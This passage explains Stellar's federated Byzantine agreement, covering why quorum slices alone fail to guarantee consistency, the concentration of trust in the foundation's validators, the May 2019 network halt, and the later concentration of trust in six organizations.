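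Slices alone don't provide consistency, because two nodes' slices may not overlap. Cachin and Tackmann show that a reader can then get an old value even if no node is corrupt. Stellar's quorums avoid this problem by including a slice for every member. For the four compute keyholders, they give the same result as the 2026 algorithm. If each holder's quorums serve as its slices, every Stellar quorum contains the ally and the court. This derivation is also new.

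Stellar's participants could choose their slices freely, but *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* (2019) found that every slice included at least one of the three validators run by the Stellar foundation. It warned that the failure of a few nodes could spread to the rest of the network. *The security of the Coordicide* (2022) cites this study as showing that two failures would be enough to bring down the whole network.

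The network stopped in May 2019, a month after the study appeared. According to *The security of the Coordicide*, operators had added too many new nodes in a short time, the network became unstable, and two nodes crashed. Operators restored service by increasing the number of validators from two to three, but the study's authors said this did not solve the underlying problem. This second-hand account was written three years later and does not say how long the network was down.

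By November 2019, trust depended less on the foundation but was still concentrated. *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019) describes a core of 20 nodes run by six organizations, in which every slice had to include nodes from five of the six. Any two organizations could therefore halt the network by going offline together, although no single one could. These figures are seven years old, so Stellar may be more or less concentrated today.
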